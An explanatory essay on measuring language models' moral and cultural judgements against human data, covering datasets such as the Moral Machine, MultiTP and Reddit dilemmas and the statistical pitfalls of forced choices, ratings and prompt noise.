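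The researchers used the benchmark to test MET, a method in which a model first selects relevant moral theories and principles from a list of 37 and then reasons from them in the user's language. Prompting alone had mixed results. With additional training, three small models improved by an average of 3.71 points on the benchmark's 100-point accuracy scale. This gain shows that the models got better at following a character's priorities, but it doesn't show that they got better at representing what Koreans or Malays think.

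*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) went furthest in using local wording. Native or near-native speakers picked 699 statements from government documents, civil rights organisations and news agencies instead of inventing scenarios. The statements come from eight countries and are in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish. *CIVICS* tests whether a model agrees with these statements, which concern immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. In the paper's experiments, models refused to respond to statements in English or in translation more often than to those in the original languages.

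A set of authentically worded statements can still be unbalanced. Pistilli and colleagues deliberately took a rights-based approach, and a typical statement calls for international initiatives against anti-LGBT legislation. It has no matching statement from the other side and no anchor item, so a model's agreement with it can't be compared with public opinion. Topics also vary by language. The German, French and Turkish material includes nothing on surrogacy, so a model's overall results in two languages may differ because the topics differ. The five people who labelled the statements all co-wrote the study, were aged 25 to 45, and were based in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

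Local details make a scenario more natural but comparisons between countries less certain. If Leila's hospital is in Germany in one version and Saudi Arabia in another, people may answer differently because of the destination, even if they agree about what she owes her father. Using the same details everywhere doesn't solve this, since a paid carer may be normal in one country and shameful in another. A better test is to give people in each country both the survey question and their own version of the scenario, as Dang and colleagues did in Vietnam. If belief in the duty to care for parents predicts the choice about equally well in both countries, the two versions are probably measuring the same disagreement.

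## Collecting human judgements on the scenarios themselves

A designer doesn't need anchor items if people judge the same scenario as the model. If 1,000 Germans and 1,000 Nigerians read about Leila, the nurse with a job offer abroad and a father who needs care, the designer can compare a model's verdict directly with theirs. The designer then doesn't have to show that a survey question about caring for parents predicts what people think Leila should do. But no survey programme collects such answers, so the designer has to find enough people in enough countries to judge enough scenarios.

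### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

A program generated the dilemmas in sessions of 13. It filled each side with one to five characters from a list of 20, including a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Two dilemmas in each session tested each of six factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness and social status. The last dilemma was entirely random. In the dilemmas that tested sex, every woman on one side had a male counterpart on the other, such as a female doctor and a male doctor. The program also varied which group would die if the car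 stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The six factors allow about 1.42 million combinations of characters, and the three extra features multiply that by 18, to roughly 26 million dilemmas.

That works out at about 1.5 decisions per dilemma for the whole world, far too few for an answer distribution. Awad and colleagues therefore pooled the dilemmas and calculated an average marginal component effect for each factor. This is the change in the probability that players spare a group when one attribute of the group changes, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age,

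effect = average over all other features of [P(spare the group if young) − P(spare the group if old)].

Here is an example with invented figures for dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians.

| Who is crossing illegally | Players who spare the young | Players who spare the old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Nobody (no signals) | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| The young | 54% | 46% | 0.08 |
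| Average | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |

The website showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than the others, so the researchers reweighted the answers to stop those dilemmas from dominating the average.

The worldwide effect for age was 0.49, one of the three largest, along with those for sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives. Every age dilemma set younger characters against older ones, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means that players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. Even for one of the strongest preferences in the experiment, then, about a quarter of decisions went the other way. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

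An effect of this kind also can't show who disagrees with whom. The average can be the same whether a quarter of players always save the old or every player saves the old when the young are jaywalking, but players disagree with each other only in the first case.

### Three clusters and a self-selected crowd

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents, standardised the nine effects, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference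 for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

The clusters mostly differ in how strongly players favour one side, but standardising the effects can easily make these differences look like opposite verdicts. The project's public website goes further and rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes its human reference values from this site. The values for sparing more people are 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan's zero means that its players had the weakest preference of the 117 countries shown, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths.

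Small national samples add a lot of noise. The smallest sample in the clustering had 101 people. If each played one session, they made about 200 decisions about age, so the margin of error for that country's age effect is roughly 0.12.

The players were also volunteers who had found a popular website. Awad and colleagues accept that the sample may not match any country's population, though they think it resembles the internet-connected people likely to buy driverless cars early. They cite as evidence of reliability that the clusters resemble established cultural groupings and that economic conditions help to predict the answers. For example, players in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Countries culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also gave answers more similar to those of US players, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This supports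 the broad pattern, but with a correlation of that size, individual countries could easily be misplaced. Among the 492,921 players who filled in an optional survey, characteristics such as sex, income and religiosity shifted the effects by less than 0.1 and never reversed one, but this is weak evidence about people who would never visit such a site.

The forced choice causes a separate problem, because respondents could not ask the car to treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type format. If they are right, the data on sex and social status show which way people lean when they have to discriminate, and a benchmark that rewards models for leaning the same way would reward something most people might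 reject.

### The trolley dilemmas in more than 40 countries

The same website had a "Classic" mode with only three dilemmas, so each one collected many answers. In all of them, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one. In Switch, he diverts the car to a side track where one person stands. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the car stops only because it hits that one person. In Footbridge, he pushes a large person into the car's path.

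Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed responses from 70,000 participants, with at least 200 in every country. The share who favoured the sacrifice, averaged across countries, was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels differed. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice the one person than Chinese or Japanese participants were, although Asian countries differed widely from one another.

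Bago, Hartanto and Tiong (2022) tested the psychology behind this order in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*. People in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries were all less willing to sacrifice someone when it took personal force, such as a push. It remained unclear in the Eastern and Southern groups whether force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of such research, people in all 45 countries favoured the sacrifice more in the switch dilemma than in the footbridge dilemma.

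The studies differ on what explains the levels of acceptance. Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of sacrifice rises with relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). The researchers suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid endorsing sacrifice because it makes them look untrustworthy. Bago and colleagues found no strong link with individualism or collectivism, so a benchmark designer has little reason to use either to predict a country's answers.

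A benchmark can use these results to check both the order and the level of a model's approval rates. A model that approves of 95% of sacrifices in Switch, 90% in Loop and 85% in Footbridge ranks the scenarios in the same order as people do but badly overstates support for the push. Footbridge is the only one of the three that clearly divides people in the average country, since the minority is 19% for Switch and 28% for Loop. With only 200 answers from a country, the minority has to reach about 32% before the designer can be confident that its true share is at least 25%.

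The sample is again unusual. Of about 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues suspect that this may partly explain the high support for pushing someone off a bridge.

### From pictures to text in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) turned the Moral Machine into MultiTP, a test for language models. They wrote 460 short English dilemmas covering the six character factors and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Showing each dilemma's two groups in both orders gave 98,440 prompts. To discourage refusals, the researchers began the answer themselves with words like "The car should save" and let the model finish the sentence.

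For each factor they recorded how often the model made the default choice, such as saving the young. The six shares form a list p, and the misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the human list and the model's:

misalignment = √[Σ (p_human − p_model)²].

It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. The human data are grouped by country and the model's answers by language, so a country with several languages gets an average of their scores, weighted by number of speakers.

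Only three of the 19 models had misalignment scores below 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side on a given factor. Misalignment was no greater in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

A low misalignment score can't by itself distinguish a model that has learned the human split from one that chooses at random. Suppose people make the default choice on the six factors 80, 75, 75, 65, 60 and 55% of the time. A model that always sides with the majority has a misalignment of 0.81, while a model that flips a coin every time scores 0.50 and would count among the best. The score should therefore be reported with the six separate shares.

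MultiTP also has to treat language as a stand-in for country. Spain belongs to the Western cluster and Spanish-speaking Latin America to the Southern one, but a model asked in Spanish gives a single set of answers, which can't match both. Llama 3.1 70B gave animals more weight in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages, but this could reflect poor translation or the model's weak command of those languages as easily as anything about Georgians or Filipinos.

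People and models also faced slightly different tasks. Players looked at pictures and could open a written description, whereas the models read text. The human and model averages being compared also come from different sets of dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) had already objected that benchmarks of this kind can only measure how people judge a dilemma on average. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such datasets, describes how new datasets build on old ones and obscure their shortcomings. MultiTP is an example because it inherits the volunteer sample and the forced choice.

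### Everyday dilemmas with many verdicts

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 22,451 Reddit posts in which people asked others to judge real problems, such as whether the writer was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The posts came from the same forum as the longer ETHICS stories. Hendrycks and colleagues had kept only the stories on which 95% of voters agreed, whereas Russo and colleagues kept the full split between readers who thought the writer was in the right and those who didn't.

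Models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, and they tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post to remove the forum's style, and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. However, the human verdicts are on the original posts, while the models judged the rewritten ones. A check with human readers found that both versions conveyed the same key facts, but did not test whether readers would reach the same verdict.

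Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. The best single models differed from people by 0.25 on average, and a "council" that pooled answers from all the models differed by 0.22. Models came close where at least 90% of people agreed, but where opinion was almost evenly split, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council.

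Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always sides with the majority will have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.50 when they are evenly divided, however well it understands the dilemma. Chance also adds to the gap. Even if a model and the public were both truly split 50-50, 32 answers from each would differ by about 0.10 on average. A gap of 0.34 is well above that, and means that a typical model gave one of the verdicts about 84% of the time on questions that divided people evenly.

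The written reasons differed more than the verdicts. A model extracted 3,783 expressions of value from the human and machine explanations, and clustering, relabelling and review by five people reduced them to 60 values. Humans and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some difference was to be expected, because 32 different people will offer more varied reasons than one model run 32 times.

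Russo and colleagues reduced the gap by giving the model a sample of the values people invoke on the topic and asking it to reason from them. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%.

The dataset can represent disagreement only among the forum's users. They are mostly aged 18 to 29, according to the science magazine Nautilus, which adds that the forum's dilemmas may be less representative of societies that emphasise social obligation and harmony. Translating the posts doesn't widen the human sample. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) gave five models 847 posts from the same forum and found the models more lenient than the readers. The models' verdicts changed when the posts appeared in another language, but the study had no new human verdicts in that language, so it is unclear whether the change was an improvement.

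### Google's situational tests

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, based the scenarios in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* on psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. A model turned the questionnaires' statements into requests for advice with two possible actions, and three people had to approve each scenario. Ten other people then chose the better action in each of the 2,262 approved scenarios. The scenarios concern tact and temperament more than right and wrong, but they also test whether a model's advice varies where people's preferences do.

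Each of the 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and an LLM judge matched the replies to the two actions. When people were evenly split, a model's replies still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time, whereas ten coin flips would average 62%. A user who switches to another company's assistant is therefore unlikely to get a different answer.

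Even strong models sometimes opposed a clear human majority. In one scenario, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine out of ten people thought the manager should hide this fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it to build trust. When 80–90% of people agreed on an action, the stronger models chose the other one in roughly 15–20% of cases.

Ten answers are weak evidence of a consensus. If a population is evenly divided, a random panel of ten will produce a majority of at least eight about 11% of the time. Some apparent violations of consensus may therefore come from scenarios on which the public is split. The finding that models are too uniform is much more reliable because it is based on a pattern across hundreds of scenarios.

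The tests also give a reason to prefer scenarios to direct questions. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios where people disagreed.

### People who are undecided

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used experiments that help distinguish indecision from firm disagreement. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, based on details such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. One version also let them flip a coin instead of choosing.

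In 14 comparisons without the coin, people went against the majority 17.3% of the time, while the eight models listed did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The researchers then used comparisons from earlier work that were designed either to have an obvious answer or to set one consideration against another. In the obvious cases, typically more than 90% of people agreed, and the models agreed with them. In several of the contested cases, most models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. For example, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time spent waiting.

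On the contested kidney cases, models often decisively favoured the less common view. This adds to the results from Reddit and Google, because a model that always gives the majority's answer is too certain but does at least match the most common view.

People chose the coin-flip option across most of the comparisons, while models rarely chose it. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

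Training on human decisions helped models predict what people chose, but helped less in predicting when they would flip a coin. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more per person. The best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% accuracy without the coin and from 45% to 66% with it. A simple decision tree did about as well. The trained models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

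### Open answers

All these studies offer two or three options, which the researchers chose. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, instead asked the open question "What is the moral of this story?" One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant who won't feed the grasshopper may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people with food should share it.

One study took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different language, and translated each summary into the other 13 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, for a total of 588. Software then converted each moral into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Translation had no detectable effect on how much two readers agreed.

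Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Those written by two people in the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Wu and Piper see this as a small but potentially meaningful cultural effect. It could also be chance, and either way most of the variation was between individuals. GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals were closer to a typical human answer than two people's answers were to each other. The models' morals varied much less across languages than the human ones and drew on a narrower set of values.

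Open answers add a source of error because participants can ask a chatbot to write them. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like a model's output. This was sensible, but it also removes any people who think like the models, which makes humans and models look more different. To check their results, they repeated the analyses with the discarded answers where they could.

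### What direct judgements cost

Asking people directly about the scenarios avoids having to predict their choices from survey measures. In Vietnam, Dang and colleagues found that only about half of those measures clearly predicted people's choices. But the World Values Survey can use 1,200 interviews per country to answer a few hundred reusable questions, while a benchmark has to pay for answers to every new scenario. To limit this cost, existing collections gather fewer answers, cover fewer countries or use lower-quality samples.

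| Collection | Human answers per scenario | Margin of error at an even split | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, trolley dilemmas | At least 200 per country | 7 points | Volunteers in 42 countries, mostly young men |
| Dickerson and colleagues, contested kidney cases | 150 | 8 points | Mostly people in rich Western countries |
| Russo and colleagues | 32 | 17 points | Users of one Reddit forum |
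| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 10 | 31 points | Paid annotators, pooled |
| Wu and Piper | 3 per language | Open answers | Online workers in 14 language groups |

The margins assume random sampling, so the true uncertainty about any national population is larger. Only the trolley collection has enough answers to show how people in a country split on a particular dilemma, and it contains three dilemmas.

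Suppose a designer wants 200 answers to each of 300 scenarios in 20 countries. That is 1.2 million answers, or 40,000 people if each judges 30 scenarios. Collecting 1,200 answers per scenario in each country, as many as a good values survey gets per question, would take 240,000 people. Most research groups can't afford representative samples on that scale, so they realistically have to choose between describing each country well on a few scenarios and describing a pooled crowd on many.

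Survey questions can still help with the sampling problem. The designer can ask each volunteer a few World Values Survey questions along with the scenarios and compare the answers with the national results. If 60% of Nigerian volunteers accept divorce but only 30% of Nigerians in the national survey do, the sample is unrepresentative, and the designer can give more weight to the volunteers who reject divorce. This assumes that those volunteers judge the scenarios much as other Nigerians who reject divorce would. Weighting also can't supply the views of people who don't use the internet if none of them took part.

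## Getting a stable value judgement out of a model

The comparison requires the model's own verdict as well as a reliable set of human answers. There are five common ways to get a model's judgement on Leila, the nurse whose father needs care.

| Format | What the researcher records | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "A" (take the post) or "B" (stay) | A habit of picking one position or letter, or a verdict the model wouldn't otherwise give |
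| Rating | How acceptable leaving is, from 1 to 10 | A leaning towards high numbers, low numbers or the midpoint |
| Free advice | A reply in the model's own words, which a person or an LLM judge then classifies | Classification errors, and replies that contain no verdict |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write "A" or "B" next | A preference for one letter, and refusals that go uncounted |
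| Repeated sampling | The share of each verdict over many separate runs | The quirks of one wording, repeated many times |

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. A researcher who can see these probabilities gets the split between "A" and "B" from a single query. But suppose a model gives "A" 3% and "B" 1%, and spreads the other 96% over openings such as "I can't choose for her". If the researcher rescales the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 100%, the benchmark records 75% support for A from a model that nearly always declines to choose. The method also skips any reasoning the model would normally write first.

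The usefulness of repeated sampling depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random each reply is. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so 100 runs may reveal no more than a single run.

### Forced choices and free advice

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when they are not forced to choose an answer. It used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that gave this quiz to language models, 10 instructed the models to pick one of the four answers.

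Without that instruction, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one failed to about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were outright refusals. A designer interested in Overton pluralism might consider many of those replies good answers, but the quiz counts them as invalid.

Some prompts pressured the model to choose by claiming that the user would otherwise lose their job. The two versions of GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers, and the Llama 2 models, which had followed plainer instructions, stopped complying. A forced-choice benchmark may therefore compare models that choose with models that give no valid answer.

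Small changes of wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, which suggests that the format itself pushed the answers towards disagreement. These longer answers weren't entirely free, since the models were still told to take a clear stance.

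Those models are now old, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found similar problems in newer ones. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B dilemmas from the Reddit forum where readers decide who is in the wrong. In the standard format, the model chose a verdict from a fixed list and then explained it. Repeating the standard question changed about 8% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8%, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the dilemma, with no instructions, changed 55%.

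The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% in the free replies, 21% of which gave no verdict. Part of the 55% is classification error, because another model had to sort the free replies into categories. Two people who sorted a sample weighted towards ambiguous replies agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, but on whether the reply blamed the narrator 89% of the time.

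Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied, including the way the story is told. That comparison is less secure than it looks because the format tests used equal numbers of dilemmas from four verdict categories, while the story tests used the forum's natural mix, in which more than half the verdicts blamed the other person. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, so the format tests had a larger share of dilemmas with less stable verdicts.

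Neither free advice nor a forced choice reveals the model's "real" opinion. Free advice is the better test if the benchmark is meant to predict what a user will read. A forced choice is better for comparing a model with survey respondents who had to choose between two options, because the model then faces the same kind of choice they did.

### Ratings and neutral midpoints

A rating scale lets a model express a moderate view, but whether the scale has a midpoint can determine the result. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose the midpoint, "no preference", for every pair.

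Khan and colleagues therefore caution against calling the forced result a deep bias. The neutral answers are also doubtful, because training may have taught the model that "no preference" is the safe answer. As with the Moral Machine's players, a forced choice shows only which option a model favours when it has to pick one, but that matters if someone lets it allocate scarce medicine.

Ratings also suffer from response bias, the leaning towards one end of the scale that distorts some human surveys too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated this bias from real differences by using statements that point in opposite directions. If F is the average rating of statements in favour of something, R the average rating of statements against it, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

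attitude = m + (F − R) / 2
bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

Suppose a model rates "a son should let his parents choose his wife" and "a son should choose his own wife" on a five-point scale. If it gives both a 4, its attitude score is a neutral 3 and its bias is +1. If it gives the first a 5 and the second a 1, its attitude score is 5 and its bias is 0.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among nearly 21,000 people. Commercial models were less biased than freely downloadable ones, but their bias wasn't consistently as low as people's. In a wider set of 29 questionnaires and tasks, models looked consistent mainly where most items were scored in the same direction, whether the researchers used written answers or token probabilities.

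*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that models have coherent and fairly stable psychological profiles. Stability alone can't settle the disagreement, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is stable too.

They studied personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may differ for moral questions. But the same problem can affect the World Values Survey's items on justifiable actions, because a higher number means more approval on all of them. A model that tends to pick high numbers whatever the question would look permissive about everything from divorce to tax fraud.

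### Order, point of view and irrelevant details

Khan and colleagues also reversed the order of the answers to 180 opinion questions and changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the text of an option. They tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, so a change of layout could move a model further than a country typically differs from the international average.

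Some changes to a story alter a model's verdict far more often than others. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, adding a sentence about the weather or removing an unimportant one altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than repeating the question did. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%. In one dilemma, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence is arguably evidence about him, so not every change of verdict is a mistake. Models that write out long reasoning before answering weren't much steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

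*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether text meant to evoke a mood changes a model's moral judgements. Psychologists have reported that people help strangers more readily near a pleasant smell and less readily near a noisy lawnmower. The researchers placed short passages about a picnic, a morning routine or a foul smell before moral scenarios, and read the token probabilities of each answer. For two-option scenarios, they presented the options in both orders and averaged the results.

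On 680 dilemmas in which both actions broke some moral rule, the passages shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even where one action was clearly right, unpleasant passages lowered its probability by 30 points in a small Llama model. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce these shifts.

In the clear-cut scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so most of the 30-point drop came from adding any passage at all. Mood had a stronger effect when a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday behaviour, where unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones. Most of the models tested were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, so these figures shouldn't be applied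 to the largest current models. They do show that adding a short scene-setting passage before each scenario can change a benchmark's results.

Khan and colleagues tested two further assumptions. One was that a model that matches a culture on a few topics will match it on others. They grouped 65 countries by one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and compared the groups with those based on all six. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping at close to chance level, both for real national data and for models answering on behalf of countries. A model's match with a culture on attitudes to authority is therefore weak evidence that it will match on family or religion, partly because a country's own values on one topic don't reliably predict its values on others.

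The other assumption was that instructions can make a model answer like people from a named country. The distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt tuned on half of the questions and human answers reduced this to 1.94 times. Some of the gap probably comes from averaging, since national averages cluster together while a model has to pick whole options. A single citizen's answers could be far from every country's average for the same reason.

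### The noise-to-signal ratio

To quantify these concerns, Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map and measured how much each model's answers changed for reasons unrelated to the question. They needed three quantities for each model m and question q.

1. Sampling noise, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of ten answers to one fixed prompt.
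2. Prompt noise, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". The survey question itself stayed the same.
3. "Cultural signal", σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

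The noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q).

On the abortion question, the noise in the answers from Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, is about twice the typical difference between models: (1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46 = 1.95. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how Yi-6B differs from the rest.

Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 had enough answers to compute a ratio. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14. The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-oriented model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and none for the small Qwen2.5-3B.

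Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the cultural map, about the distance between some countries. This was the largest shift, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. Mistral-7B gave usable answers to only 18 of the 30 versions of the questions on God and abortion, so some of its movement may reflect which versions it answered.

Models refused to answer some of the most divisive questions. Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer to any of the 30 versions of the question on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly left these cases undefined, because a model that never answers has no variation and would otherwise look perfectly stable.

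One weakness of the ratio is that its denominator, the "cultural signal", measures the spread between the 12 models tested, not differences between human cultures. Yi-6B was noisier on homosexuality than on abortion (3.49 against 2.85), yet its ratio was lower (1.62 against 1.95) because the models disagreed more about homosexuality. Adding one model with eccentric answers would lower the other models' ratios without making them more stable. If all the models agreed closely, even slight noise would produce a high ratio. For a benchmark about human disagreement, the spread between countries would be a better denominator.

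Adding the two standard deviations also overstates the total noise. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual formula is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), so two standard deviations of 0.5 combine to about 0.7, not 1. Applying this formula to the published figures leaves roughly 37 of the 117 ratios above 1.

However, the study probably understates the noise in models reached through an API, a developer's online connection to its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows zero sampling noise on every question because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it on deterministic settings. They explain that its API offers no seed, a number that makes a random run repeatable. But they could have measured variation without a seed by asking the same question ten times at an ordinary temperature. For the two GPT models, they measured sampling noise with only one version of the prompt.

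Claude's answers changed with the wording. On homosexuality, 25 of the 29 alternative prompts produced a different rating from the first prompt. The study calls these "sign flips", but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many were probably small changes in rating that left the verdict the same.

A ratio above 1 is a good reason to distrust a single answer, but an average over many prompts can still be precise. Yi-6B's prompt noise on abortion is 1.37, so the average over 30 versions of the prompt has a standard error of 1.37 / √30 = 0.25, if those versions are a fair sample of the ways people ask. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all 30 versions share, such as one caused by asking in English or by the direction of the scale.

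### Whether stated values predict decisions

A model could answer a values questionnaire consistently and still give advice that conflicts with its answers. Google had already found such a gap in tests of impulsiveness, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined a much wider range of values. Its benchmark, VALACT-15K, contains 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics.

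For every post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one, a father plans to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting the mother. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting, focus on the child's enjoyment or appeal to family traditions. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered the questions and completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Fifty-five Americans also did both, though each received only a sample of the scenarios. Eight of them failed the attention checks.

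The ten models made nearly identical decisions overall. Huang and colleagues counted how often each model chose each of the ten values, and these counts correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The models could still have picked different actions in individual dilemmas, because two models can choose benevolence equally often but in different cases. The contrast with people is also exaggerated, because each person's profile is based on only about 107 scenarios. Each value was available in roughly 43 of them, so a share of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, under five different prompts. A fairer comparison would give each model 107 questions as well.

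The average profile of the 47 remaining participants correlated at 0.99 with the models' average profile. People and models may share the same priorities on average, or some values may have come with better advice, since two models wrote all the options. If the "power" option is usually a bad way to treat a colleague, almost everyone will avoid it whatever they think of power.

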